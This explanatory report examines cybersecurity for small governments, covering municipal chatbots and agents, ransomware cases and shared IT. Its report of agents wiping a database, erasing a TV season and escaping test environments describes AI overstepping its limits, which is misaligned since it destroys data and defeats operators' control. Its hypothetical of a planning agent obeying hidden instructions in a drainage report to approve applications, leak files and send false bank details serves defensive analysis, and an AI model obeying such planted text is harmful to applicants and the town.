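Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security products. Gambit published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding. Claims to have found the first attack of its kind deserve particular caution. In August 2025, the security company ESET said it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, but this turned out to be a university prototype that no criminal had used.

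The evidence is strongest for the Mexican case because several companies examined it. Check Point Research emphasises that investigators recovered the attacker's own records. Trend Micro found logs separately and used technical traces from published reports to confirm that they came from the same attacker. Dragos analysed files that Gambit had already recovered, so its work tests Gambit's interpretation more than the source of the files.

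Even authentic attacker records can be misleading about what victims lost. JADEPUFFER's agent wrote in its code that it had copied the data elsewhere, but Sysdig found no evidence of this. In Thailand, some of the recovered files showed only that the attacker had reached a login page, which any visitor could do. Public bodies also have reasons to deny breaches or say nothing. Settling the dispute over Mexico's electoral institute, for example, would require evidence from the institute's own systems.

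Identifying the attackers is even harder. Trend Micro initially suspected that the Mexican campaign and one against Brazilian banks were related, because their tools and methods overlapped. It separated them mainly because one attacker worked in Spanish and the other in Portuguese. Different criminals who ask similar models for help may end up with similar methods and become harder to tell apart. Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

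The known cases also overrepresent careless attackers. Gambit, Trend Micro and Hunt.io all found material that attackers had left exposed. In the Zhuhai case, the agent exposed the operation by starting a file server in the attacker's main folder. Anthropic's reports cover only people who used Claude. An attacker who runs an open model on a well-secured server could escape both kinds of detection.

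## What goes wrong when an under-resourced body runs AI agents itself?

An AI agent that a town uses to answer residents or handle their applications can harm people even when no criminal is involved. It can also let an outsider get into the town's systems without a stolen password. Most local governments that use AI still use it to draft and summarise text, but some tools now take actions too.

### How far adoption has gone

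In 2026 the University of Wisconsin-Oshkosh surveyed 579 city and village leaders in Wisconsin, and 92 replied. Those interested in AI were probably more likely to do so. About 49% of respondents said they used AI occasionally and 16% frequently, according to WisBusiness' *Local government leaders report limited AI usage* (2026). The communities of leaders who used AI had 7,403 residents on average, compared with 2,279 where leaders rarely or never used it. Of the users, 58% kept to general office tools for tasks such as drafting emails, 13% had a public-facing tool such as a chatbot, and 2% applied AI to large, complex problems.

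Figures for the smallest places are even less reliable. A 2024 survey by ICMA, the association of city and county managers, found that 92% of municipalities with fewer than 5,000 people used AI. Only 12 such places responded, according to Route Fifty's *While Washington talks AI, 16,000 small towns are on their own* (2026). In another survey reported by ICMA, 46% of 2,000 state and local employees used AI at work and 17% used it daily. In Britain, the share of councils using no AI fell from 19% to 11% in a year, according to The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain*.

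Agents are much rarer. *Beyond Generation* (2026), from the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), reports that eight states had some agentic tools in production. NASCIO expects most states to adopt agents gradually. A tool that drafts letters starts to store what a resident has told it, then files a help ticket or fills in a form, and later guides an application from arrival to decision. Sometimes staff let the same software do more, so an office could end up running an agent without having decided to.

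Los Angeles, Austin and Honolulu use AI to speed up planning and permits, according to Heaton. Texas's transport department is piloting an agent that helps assign complaints to staff. Alaska is considering one that would fill in forms, check eligibility and complete government transactions for residents.

Public bodies often start using AI before they have rules for it or records of its use. When Will County, Illinois, surveyed its departments, it found eleven already using AI, including the sheriff's office, which had Draft One, a program from the police supplier Axon. The county started drafting a full policy only after that, according to Beecher Local's *Will County Survey Reveals Widespread AI Use as IT Drafts Governance Policy* (2026). *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports a survey of 35 people, mostly senior staff in small Pennsylvania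 governments. Two-thirds used AI at work at least monthly, more than a quarter used free personal accounts for work, and most had no AI policy. Even at state level, many of the new AI leadership posts lack staff, funding and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026).

The National Association of Counties' *Key AI Issues Facing U.S. Counties* (2026) advises members to keep a registry of every AI system they use. New York City has to publish a similar list by law, and its latest covers 86 tools at 19 agencies, up from 31 at 11 in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Without such a list, a county cannot say which tools can open which files, or which ones to switch off when something goes wrong.

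### Wrong answers that residents act on

A town's chatbot can use the town's web pages to write a fluent answer that is wrong. A resident has no reason to doubt an official site, so they act on the answer. The town finds out only if someone complains and a staff member connects the complaint to the chatbot.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in September 2023 to explain rules to business owners, is the best-documented case. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts that when reporters tested it in 2024, its answers would have led employers to take a cut of workers' tips, landlords to turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and shops to refuse cash, all of which are illegal. The city left it online, according to Offenhartz's *New York City’s AI chatbot* (2024). The city added a warning against using the answers as professional advice, although THE CITY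 (2024) found that the chatbot itself told users they could.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes auditors asking the city's chatbot the same question about business rubbish twice. It first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer. The auditors warned that this sensitivity to wording could disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

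The city and its auditors also disagreed about how to measure the problem. In July and August 2025, people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, while the city reported negative feedback on about 2.25% of all responses. Both figures seem to be based on much the same 50 negative ratings. The 71% figure probably overstates dissatisfaction because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, and the 2.25% figure probably understates it because people who leave no rating may also be dissatisfied. The city also claimed more than 95% accuracy. The auditors recalculated the figure for August from the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. At about 1,100 questions a month, roughly 80 to 170 would not get an accurate answer.

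In January 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who was looking for savings, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, nearly two years after tests first exposed its errors.

New York is not a low-capacity institution, though a shortage of technical staff had led it to hire about 50 vendors for the wider MyCity project. It had investigative reporters and a professional audit office to check the chatbot, while a small town may have neither. But a town clerk who knows the local rules could easily copy part of the auditors' method by asking a chatbot 20 familiar questions and repeating each one in different words, and could learn a good deal in an afternoon.

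### More files than the task needs

An office that wants an agent to answer questions about permits has to connect it to the permit files. The quickest way is to use an existing staff account, which may also give access to personnel files, legal advice and police correspondence. The agent then searches everything the account has access to, and material from a confidential file can turn up in a reply to someone with no right to see it. If nobody keeps logs, the office cannot later find out what the agent read.

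Heaton cites an IBM study in which 97% of AI-related security incidents involved systems without proper limits on access. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of trouble-free AI systems also lacked such limits, which could be high too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a clearer example, in which an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly erased a finished season weeks before release. Whatever the agent was trying to do, it could not have erased the season without that access.

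A prominent case of government files reaching the wrong AI system involved a person rather than an agent. In mid-2025 the acting director of CISA, the US federal cyber defence agency, reportedly put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT. Automated alerts went off and the Department of Homeland Security began a review, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1360*. A town without such alerts would probably never have found out about the upload.

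Many local government staff could cause similar leaks. The *New York County AI and GenAI Productivity Survey* (2026), by the New York State Association of Counties (NYSAC), covered 299 staff in 29 counties. It found that 63% handled confidential data, and 57% of those used generative AI without clear guardrails. That is about 36% of everyone surveyed, though the survey does not show how many put confidential material into the tools. When an agent has an account with broad access, employees no longer even choose which files to upload.

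An under-resourced body is more likely to give an AI agent broad access. Suppliers have some reason to make broad access the default, because a tool that can reach everything works well on the first day. Narrowing that access takes someone who understands both the tool and the town's files. Half of the Pennsylvania respondents named lack of staff expertise as a barrier to responsible use, and 38% named budgets.

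### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and outsiders' documents as text, and cannot reliably distinguish them. If a town's agent mistakes a planted sentence for an instruction, it carries it out with whatever access it has, in the town's name.

Capsule Security, a security company, found that attackers could use public forms to make agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio or Salesforce's Agentforce release sensitive company data, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Microsoft and Salesforce both issued fixes. Central fixes suit small customers because one supplier can protect thousands of offices. But they do not remove the underlying weakness, and each customer still decides how much data its agent can reach.

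The Center for Internet Security reports in *Prompt Injections* (2026) that attackers are already testing prompt injection to steal information and gain access to networks, and considers it a likely growing threat to state and local governments. Public bodies are unusually exposed because planning offices, court clerks and benefits teams have a duty to read documents from strangers, whereas a company can ignore an unsolicited PDF.

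### Actions that nobody reviews

An agent can also do damage without reading any hostile text. For example, a manager might give an agent a loose goal, such as clearing up duplicate records. The agent meets an obstacle and chooses a drastic way round it, the system permits the action, and nobody is watching. StateTech's *When AI Agents Go Too Far* (2026) identifies the same combination of excessive permissions and poorly defined objectives as a danger for governments.

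The clearest cases come from companies. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the programming tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. No supervisor could have stepped in that fast, so a person has to approve such an action before it happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused harm with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such harm, and its count does not measure how often agents fail, but it does show that the Cursor case was not isolated. Even AI developers have had trouble containing agents. Planetizen's *When AI goes rogue*, written for town planners, notes that four major laboratories disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their agents had got out of test environments.

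Staff would notice a deleted database, but an agent that wrongly alters one record in fifty could go undetected for months. By then, the town's recent backups would contain the errors too. Correcting them would require a log of every change, and a small office may never have turned logging on.

Staff cuts would make recovery harder. When ransomware stopped Lake City's computers, employees wrote receipts by hand because they knew how to do the work. If a town hands permit intake to an agent and leaves the intake post empty, it may have nobody who can do the job on paper when the agent fails.

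### A planning office with an agent

A hypothetical town has one planner and receives 1,000 planning applications a year. Its AI agent opens each application, checks that the documents are complete, emails the applicant about anything missing, and updates the record. A dishonest applicant hides instructions in a drainage report where a human reader will not see them. The instructions are for the agent to mark the application approved, send other applicants' files to an outside address, and email every current applicant new bank details for paying fees.

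If the agent obeys, the damage depends on its access. In the table, "broad access" means the agent uses the planner's own account. "Limited access" means it can open only the application it is working on, write only to the address on file for that application, and change only a box that marks the documents complete.

| Effect of the hidden text | Broad access, no sign-off | Limited access, no sign-off | Limited access with sign-off |
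|---|---|---|---|
| Application marked approved | Happens | Impossible | Impossible |
| Other applicants' files sent out | Happens | Impossible | Impossible |
| False bank details sent to all applicants | Happens, from the town's real address | Impossible | Impossible |
| Incomplete application marked complete | Happens | Happens | Planner can catch it |

Limiting the agent's access prevents the three worst outcomes, however cleverly the applicant words the hidden text. Sign-off adds protection against the fourth if the planner looks at the documents as well as the agent's summary, because the hidden text could have distorted the summary too.

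Requiring a planner to sign off on the agent's actions is a much weaker defence if the agent's access isn't also limited. Suppose the agent follows hidden instructions 5% of the time. An attacker who tries ten times then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. A planner who catches nine bad actions in ten reduces that chance to about 5%. With 50 attempts, the chance is 92% without the planner and 22% with one. Planning applications usually carry a fee, which discourages repeated attempts, but attackers can try for free if the agent also reads the office's general inbox.

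Checking the agent's actions also takes the planner time. At three actions per application and two minutes per check, sign-off takes 100 hours a year. The planner probably wanted an agent because they were overworked, and will be tempted to approve actions in batches without reading them. Restricting sign-off to the riskiest tenth of actions would cut the burden to ten hours and make careful reading more likely. NASCIO recommends human approval for destructive or sensitive actions, along with minimum permissions, passwords that expire quickly and tamper-proof records of the agent's actions.

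Some towns cannot easily follow this advice because their old permit software may offer only one kind of account, with full access. Having the agent only draft emails and suggest changes, while the planner sends the emails and edits the records, is then safer but saves less time. If the permit system also gives access to county or state records, an attacker could use hidden text to reach those records through the agent's full-access account.

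### Time saved and the cost of delay

Understaffed offices have the most to gain from agents. NASCIO argues that agents could help states clear backlogs as older employees retire and demand for services grows. Someone stuck in an ordinary backlog can suffer in the same way as the Hackney resident who waited for her housing benefit. If a town refuses every new tool, its residents keep waiting, and its staff may turn to personal AI accounts that nobody oversees.

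Measured gains are modest so far. In the New York county survey, 77% of the 168 users who answered questions about productivity reported some improvement, and 23% said they saved at least three hours a week, or about 8% of a 37.5-hour week. These are employees' own estimates for writing reports, drafting emails and doing research. The survey did not measure whether residents got decisions sooner or whether errors increased. NASCIO gives much larger figures for agents, including time savings of 30% to 60%, but it adapted them from a business book, not from measurements in state governments.

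Leaders in the Wisconsin survey thought AI had the most potential in dealing with residents, which is where New York's chatbot failed. Simpler software may sometimes help more. New York's auditors found that 65,369 of the 140,760 childcare applications submitted through MyCity, or 46%, were ineligible. They recommended a basic check of the child's age and the household's income to warn people before they applied. The city objected that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social services agencies and that some families qualify for exceptions. The auditors replied that a warning would not decide eligibility. A check like this needs no language model, gives the same answer whenever the same details are entered, and cannot follow instructions written in a PDF.

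## Do shared services make small governments safer?

One IT employee cannot monitor a town's network at night, limit what each AI tool can access and also rebuild the servers after an attack. By sharing services, several towns can often afford work that none could afford alone. But an intruder who breaks into a service with access to all their networks can reach every town. Texas towns saw both the risk and the benefit of sharing in August 2019, when criminals got in through a common supplier and a state-led team helped the towns recover.

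### Texas, August 2019

On the morning of August 16, 2019, more than 20 public bodies in Texas reported ransomware attacks. Most were smaller local governments, according to a statement from the state's IT agency, reposted as *Texas DIR issues update on coordinated ransomware attack on multiple government agencies* (2019). SecurityWeek gives the final count as 22 and Smart Cities Dive (2019) as 23.

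*Holy Moly* (Ocampo and Bronk, 2021), a University of Houston paper, traces the attack to TSM Consulting Services, a company that linked local police agencies to a statewide law enforcement database. TSM maintained its customers' machines with a remote-access program and left the program's control page open to the internet. Once the attacker controlled that program, they could do anything on each customer's computers that TSM's technicians could. The state's investigators found that the attacker had access for about 14 days before the attack.

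The attackers got into all the towns the same way, but those with little or no plan for handling an incident generally fared worst. Borger, a city of about 13,000, received a demand for $2.5 million, but its backups made recovery easier. None of the towns paid.

Texas had prepared for such an attack. A 2017 law required the state's IT agency to write an incident response plan, and the agency then practised it in exercises. Another law, passed two months before the attack, let the governor use the National Guard for cyber defence. The state activated its operations centre on the morning of the attack and sent out teams that included Guard members and staff from a university security centre. The teams had visited every site by the fourth day. Within a week, they had cleared all the sites for rebuilding, and the towns had their most important services back. By September 9, more than half of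 the victims were operating normally.

This was a good result for 22 simultaneous attacks, but the recovery was slower than the one-week figure suggests. Ocampo and Bronk describe one small town that could not process payments or issue official documents for two weeks. It had no response plan and improvised one with help from residents and local computer repair shops. Comparitech put the average downtime for American government victims in 2019 at 15 days, so the state may have sped up the return of vital services without doing much for other services. Without the state's help, though, 22 towns would have been competing for the same private specialists in the same week, and their outages might have been far longer than average.

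The paper has some weaknesses as evidence. Its account of the towns relies on a handful of interviews, and it dates the attack to August 19, whereas state records, including the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Cybersecurity Resources for Texas Local Governments* (2019), give August 16.

### What towns can share

Sharing is attractive partly because it reduces the staff needed for night-time monitoring. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person at a screen around the clock takes four or five full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. If 70 towns each did this, they would need about 300 people. One security operations centre could watch all 70 networks with a small fraction of that number.

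The main kinds of shared service differ in what happens to the towns when the service itself fails.

| Shared service | What it does for a town | If it fails or an intruder takes it over |
|---|---|---|
| State security operations centre | Watches alerts from many networks and warns their owners | Towns lose the warnings, but their own systems keep running |
| State-funded monitoring software | Watches individual computers and can often block malicious programs | Towns lose that protection, and an intruder may gain access to the computers |
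| Joint IT department | Runs the main systems of several governments | All members can lose services at once |
| Managed service provider | Maintains customers' systems, often remotely | An intruder may reach every customer |
| State response team | Investigates attacks and helps to restore systems | Towns wait longer or hire private help |
| National Guard cyber unit | Adds trained people in an emergency | Towns wait longer or hire private help |

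In Varian's terms, spotting threats is close to the best-effort case, and remote access is close to the lowest-effort case. A company that monitors and maintains its customers' machines combines the two.

Ocampo and Bronk favour keeping tools and specialists at state level and sending them where an attack happens. They argue that giving every small community its own could be wasteful. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they recall, some communities received counter-terrorism equipment and training while others had to stretch their police budgets. They still want each town to have its own response plan and to practise it with its neighbours and the state. Many Texas towns did not know about the state's information-sharing group, which became a hub for responders in 2019.

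### Alerts blocked and outages avoided

A state that pays for monitoring can easily count the computers it covers and the alerts it blocks, but neither count measures what residents care about, which is whether the permit office stays open. Most blocked alerts would never have led to an outage. The number of alerts can also rise because the state covers more computers, criminals are trying harder, or someone has made the software more sensitive.

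An alert can work as intended without preventing an outage. In December 2019, Louisiana's Fusion Center, which shares information about threats, told the Rapides sheriff's office that someone was hacking it. The office shut down all its computers and moved much of its work to paper, and its systems were likely to stay down for days, according to Insurance Journal's *Another Cyberattack Attempt in Louisiana* (2019). The warning may have saved the office's data and spared it a ransom demand, but it didn't prevent the disruption because the intruder was already inside.

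Known attacks are so rare that it is hard to judge a shared service by counting outages, just as it is hard to test whether higher security scores prevent attacks. A state that enrolled 1,000 local governments would expect about one known attack a year, so officials would need decades of records to tell whether the programme had halved the risk or the state had just been lucky. Governments that volunteer may also be better run than those that do not, so a low attack rate among members could have little to do with the service.

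The time between a break-in and its discovery would be a more practical measure. Intruders were inside the Texas supplier's system for about two weeks and Nevada's for about three months. A monitoring service that reliably cut this to hours would leave criminals much less time to find backups and copy files. States could measure it without waiting for a disaster, by paying testers to break into members' networks and timing how long the service takes to detect them. They could also ask a town to restore one system from its backup and time the recovery.

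### State teams and the National Guard

The National Guard has had network defence teams since 1999, when they prepared for the Y2K computer date problem, and the Army National Guard added its first cyber protection team in 2014. *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (Topping, 2026) reports that a breach on October 9, 2026, took down all phone lines for Lincoln County, Nebraska, and some for its largest city, North Platte. Officials disconnected software that both governments used, the county closed its offices and courthouse early, and the governor authorised a Guard cyber team to help. Emergency calls still worked.

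A Colorado case gives better evidence that such teams help, because the same victim tried to recover first without one and then with one. In February 2018, ransomware hit the state's transport department, which trusted its backups and refused to pay. According to Ocampo and Bronk, the department's security staff removed the ransomware but checked only the areas where they had found it. The attackers still had access, and the systems failed again. The state then declared an emergency, and about six Guard specialists helped to organise a wider search, which succeeded. Some of the improvement must have come from knowing that the first clean-up had failed, but the case still shows the value of experience with several such attacks, which a small town's IT employee probably lacks.

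The Guard can borrow skills that towns cannot hire. One senior reservist in the Texas response also had a full-time technical job at Dell. But there are few such people, and most are needed elsewhere. The Texas teams took four days to visit 22 sites. At that pace, visiting 200 would take more than five weeks. If criminals used AI agents to attack hundreds of towns in the same week, the last towns in the queue would be largely on their own.

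The Emergency Management Assistance Compact lets states lend each other staff and equipment in disasters, and ITIF recommends preparing it for cyberattacks. This would help when one state is overwhelmed and its neighbours are not, but a wave of attacks on many states would leave few specialists to lend. ITIF also reports that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained Army National Guard network diagrams and service members' data. An attacker could use these records to make the Guard's help less effective.

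### One provider for 72 governments

Südwestfalen-IT, in western Germany, shows how badly joint IT can fail. Two municipal providers merged to form it in 2018, and 72 municipalities, cities and districts own it and use its services. On the night of October 29, 2023, the ransomware group Akira locked its files. *Lessons Learned for Local Cybersecurity* (Schmidt, Mahula and Crompvoets, 2025) reports that the attack disrupted services for more than 1.6 million people. Residents could not get driving licences or marry, and offices lost phones, mail and the systems that paid social benefits. *Kommunalbericht 2024*, by the audit office of neighbouring Lower Saxony (Niedersächsischer Landesrechnungshof, 2024), gives a higher count of up to 153 dependent municipalities and organisations, presumably because the provider also served bodies that did not own it.

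The forensic report, *Abschlussbericht Security Incident Südwestfalen-IT* (Fielenbach, 2024), describes ordinary weaknesses. The attackers had been logging in since October 18 through the provider's remote-access system, which had a known type of weakness and did not require a second proof of identity. Investigators could not establish how the attackers got the passwords. The attackers reached only one of the provider's domains (groups of computers and accounts under common administration), but the provider used that domain to deliver much of its specialist software to all its customers.

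Staff noticed the locked files during the night and shut down and isolated the affected systems. Südwestfalen-IT (2023) says this kept the malicious software out of the municipalities' own systems. But it did not keep the town halls working, because the software that benefits clerks and other staff needed ran on the systems that had been shut down.

The provider also had valid backups, and its investigators found no concrete sign of stolen data, so it never negotiated with the criminals. It still took eleven months to restore 98% of the services its members had prioritized, out of well over 100, according to Südwestfalen-IT (2024). The backups preserved the data, but the provider had to rebuild its systems securely for dozens of governments at once. Recovery was therefore slow despite the backups, which had seemed to explain most of the difference between quick and slow recoveries in American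 towns.

Schmidt and colleagues found that the variety of software made this harder, because members had customised applications and recovery varied from city to city. The provider's managing director now wants members to use a single system for each kind of task, which would shorten recovery, according to Südwestfalen-IT. A flaw in the benefits software, for example, would then expose every member. The provider is probably right to accept this risk, since its members already shared their most serious weakness and gained little protection from running different software.

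The municipalities owned their supplier, so they had the influence over it that Nather says poor organisations lack, but they did not use it to demand better security. They paid through levies, so each new protection raised their own bills, and an assembly of elected officials oversaw the strategy. One of the two officials Schmidt and colleagues interviewed concluded that an organisation like this cannot decide certain measures democratically. Both officials thought small municipalities could not manage without joint IT, though they sat in the provider's assembly and may have been inclined to defend it.

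### Suppliers that fail without an obvious attack

A precautionary shutdown of a shared system can also cut off many public bodies at once. CrossWind Technologies supplies Valcour, which handles dispatch and records for nearly all of Vermont's police agencies and supports many fire and ambulance services. Late on November 16, 2026, the company warned the state of a possible security incident, and the state helped take Valcour offline and isolated the systems connected to it, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). Officials had not confirmed an intrusion. They also had no evidence of a link to other recent incidents, according to Flavin's *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline* (2026).

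More than two weeks later, Valcour was still down. *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026) describes police in Brattleboro recording incidents by hand and going to calls with less information about the people involved. Their chief said that response times had not suffered but that the missing information could make calls less safe. Emergency calls and the state's separate criminal history records still worked. The state hoped to have a temporary replacement by the end of the year and was considering the system that Valcour had replaced.

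Shutting down may well have been the right decision, since nobody could yet rule out that an intruder had access to almost every police department's records. But with separate systems, each department could have decided for itself whether to shut down, and most could have kept working.

Suppliers can also expose their customers' data without any interruption to service. In the 2025 breach at PowerSchool, whose software stores student records for school districts, attackers took data on more than 60 million students and nearly 10 million teachers, according to ITIF.

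### A fire district and its security company

A small body often cannot tell whether its supplier is doing the work. The St. George Fire Protection District in Louisiana is suing General Informatics, the Baton Rouge company it paid for cybersecurity, over a breach in December 2023. *La. FD sues cybersecurity firm after hackers infiltrate network* (Coffman, 2026) summarises the district's allegations, which no court has yet tested. The hackers had not locked anything, and the district's lawyers suspect they were waiting to do so.

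According to the lawsuit, the company used the same username and password for remote access to all its customers. It allegedly kept using these credentials for customers including the fire district after police told it in November 2023 that criminals had them. The same hackers had attacked another of the company's customers, a local agency that helps coordinate emergency dispatch. The district also says the company never backed up its servers, although the contract required this. General Informatics has asked for the dispute to go to arbitration.

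The district learned most of this only after police told it about the breach. A state emergency team then spent five months reviewing its network and found no internal barriers, a firewall that kept no logs, and a plain-text note containing administrator passwords. The district had to replace its servers, firewalls and backups. A state team making a much shorter visit a year earlier could have discovered that backups were missing by asking to see one. Checking suppliers may therefore be one of the most useful services a state can share, and unlike joint IT, it does not add another route into the town's network.

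### Seventy towns and one provider

Suppose 70 towns each run their own systems, and each has a 10% chance of a breach in a given year. On average, seven towns are breached each year. If they all move to one provider with a 2% yearly risk, and a breach there reaches every customer, the average falls to 0.02 × 70, or 1.4 towns a year. Most years would have no breach, but over ten years there is about an 18% chance of at least one that hits all 70 towns at the same time.

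However many towns join, a shared provider leads to fewer town breaches on average whenever its own risk is below that of a typical town. If joining cuts a town's risk from 10% to 2%, its council has little reason to think about what happens if its neighbours fail on the same day, even though a town may need its neighbours' help in an emergency. When Suisun City lost its dispatch system, its dispatchers moved to the county's centre, which would not have been possible if the county had used the same failed system.

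Counting breaches also ignores how long they last. At Comparitech's 2024 average of 30 days, seven separate breaches would cause 210 town-days of disruption a year. The shared provider's 1.4 town-breaches would cause the same amount if each lasted 150 days, so a provider whose outages average longer than that would cause more disruption than the 70 separate towns, even with one-fifth of their breach risk. Südwestfalen-IT took eleven months to restore nearly all its priority services, although many came back earlier.

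The calculation changes if criminals choose their targets, because a provider can yield a larger ransom than a town. In the invented figures used for the attacker's profit rule, one victim in five pays, a town's ransom is $100,000, and an attempt costs a human crew $8,000. Suppose now that 10% and 2% are the chances that a single attempt succeeds against a town and against the provider. An attempt on a town returns 0.1 × 0.2 × $100,000, or $2,000 on average, which is less than the $8,000 cost, so the crew stays away. If the provider's ransom equals that of all 70 towns combined, $7 million, an attempt returns 0.02 × 0.2 × $7 million, or $28,000, and the crew attacks. The provider is worth attacking as long as its ransom is above $2 million.

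On these figures, separate towns were safer against human attackers, despite their weaker defences, because they were too small to be worth attacking. An AI agent that costs $500 per attempt makes each town worth attacking too. Cheaper attacks therefore strengthen the case for sharing. The shared provider remains just as attractive a target, so it still needs much better defences than its customers had.

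### Limiting what one breach can reach

The shared provider's main problem in this example is that a breach reaches all 70 of its customers. Suppose it divides them into seven groups of ten, with separate accounts and barriers between groups, and the barriers contain nine breaches in ten. A breach then reaches an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 70, or 16, towns.

| Arrangement | Average town-breaches a year | Yearly chance that all 70 fall |
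|---|---|---|
| 70 separate towns, 10% risk each | 7 | Close to zero |
| One provider, 2% risk, no barriers | 1.4 | 2% |
| One provider, 2% risk, groups of ten | 0.32 | 0.2% |

This assumes that dividing customers into groups does not itself make a breach more likely, for example by giving the provider's staff more systems than they can maintain. The attack on Südwestfalen-IT provides some evidence that barriers help, because the attackers took over the domain that served all customers but left the other domains untouched. It also shows that the separation has to cover the software customers use every day, since separate networks help little if they all depend on one server for benefits and tax.

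Remote access played a part in the Texas and Südwestfalen-IT attacks and, according to the lawsuit, in the one on the fire district. Providers need remote access, but they rarely need it to be open all the time for all their customers. A town can ask for an account that works only on its own systems, requires a second proof of identity, and stays closed until someone at the town opens it for a particular job. This slows routine updates and could delay the provider's response to an attack in the middle of the night. A separate emergency account that sets off an alert whenever anyone uses it would be a reasonable compromise.

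Backups need protection from the provider as well as from outside criminals. If one technician's account can reach both the live files and the backups, an intruder who steals it can lock or delete both. After the 2019 attack, the Texas agency advised keeping backups separate and limiting administrator access. A small town could go further and keep its own offline copy of its most important records, such as payroll, benefits claims and utility accounts, in a format it can open without the provider's software.

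Südwestfalen-IT also plans to admit to its network only members that meet minimum security standards. This is sensible under the lowest-effort rule, but the towns most likely to fall short have the least money and staff, and turning them away would leave them with no provider. As in the example of the four towns, the other members could gain by helping to pay for the weakest member's upgrades.

Members also need a way to work while the provider is down. Vermont's police went back to older systems, paper and radio, and one of the German cities is building offline substitutes for its most important processes. These arrangements cost far less than a second provider and help whether the outage is caused by ransomware, a precautionary shutdown or a supplier's bankruptcy. They work only if employees keep practising them.

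## Do procurement standards and payment rules make them safer?

The Louisiana fire district discovered its security company's alleged failures only after a breach. Many small buyers are in a similar position, because judging a supplier takes the same expertise they are paying it to provide. Under a certification scheme, a qualified assessor checks the supplier, and a town only has to ask for the certificate. Governments also set rules for public bodies themselves, including deadlines for reporting attacks and bans on paying ransoms.

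### Certified cloud products

GovRAMP, an American non-profit, certifies cloud services. GovRAMP's *Advancing Secure Cloud Adoption for Government* describes two main levels. An independent assessor checks a product against 80 security controls for "Ready" status and more than 300 for "Authorized" status, using a catalogue by NIST, the US standards institute. Both levels involve monthly monitoring and a yearly assessment. Public buyers pay nothing and can look up approved products on a list, according to the North Carolina Department of Administration (2026).

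Texas runs its own scheme, TX-RAMP. According to Knox Systems' *What Is TX-RAMP?*, state agencies may buy only cloud services that comply with it, and the state has issued more than 2,000 certifications. The rule also covers public colleges but not towns, though towns can still benefit because a supplier certified to sell to a state university can offer a small town the same product. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Cyberstar Certificate Program Manual* (2023) encourages holders of a separate state certificate for good security practice to give priority to TX-RAMP products.

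The same TX-RAMP certificate can represent very different amounts of checking. Level 2 covers products that handle confidential information. According to a January presentation by GovRAMP (2026), Texas had begun accepting Ready status for Level 2, so a product at that level might have passed a check of 80 controls or of more than 300. Texas also grants provisional certificates, valid for up to 18 months, to suppliers still working towards full certification. A town therefore needs to ask which status a certified product has.

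The published results for both schemes are mostly adoption figures. GovRAMP's *Participating Government Organizations* lists 73 governments, including several states, Boston and an Arizona high school district. North Carolina's state agencies have had to apply GovRAMP to new cloud contracts since April 2026 (North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *GovRAMP Adoption*), and Georgia will require it for all state cloud purchases from July 2027 (Georgia Technology Authority's *GovRAMP Adoption*). These figures don't measure whether certified products suffer fewer breaches. Most participants are much larger than a small town, and GovRAMP still lists "usable models for jurisdictions of varying sizes" among its goals.

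Product certification also covers little of how people use the product. In the 2019 Texas attack, the supplier had left the control page of its remote-access program open to the internet, which certifying the program would not have revealed.

Certification may also narrow a town's choice of suppliers. In an invented example, certification costs a supplier $200,000. A company with 5,000 customers can recover this by charging each $40, but one that sells court software to 50 small counties would need $4,000 from each. The second company may stay uncertified or leave the market. Yet Carlini and colleagues expect language models to make attacks on little-used software much cheaper, so suppliers may be least likely to certify the products that most need checking.

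### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies whole organisations against five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, explains that an applicant completes an online assessment, signs it off at board level and renews it every year. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. The five controls would cover the dormant account and missing updates that the ICO identified at Hackney.

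Insurance data provide the strongest evidence that the scheme works. According to NCSC figures cited in the evaluation, certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same policy. In a 2024 speech, a British minister put the difference at 92% and said this proved the scheme's value (UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*).

A lower claim rate among certified organisations doesn't prove that the certificate works, because careful organisations are more likely to seek one. Suppose that 1% of careful organisations and 11% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect. If 90% of certified organisations are careful, compared with 10% of the others, the certified group makes two claims per 100 organisations and the others make ten. That is 80% fewer claims, but it requires an extreme difference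 in carefulness between the groups. If the shares were 70% and 40%, the certified group would make 43% fewer claims. A moderate difference in carefulness could therefore explain about half of the reported effect, and the certificate might explain the rest.

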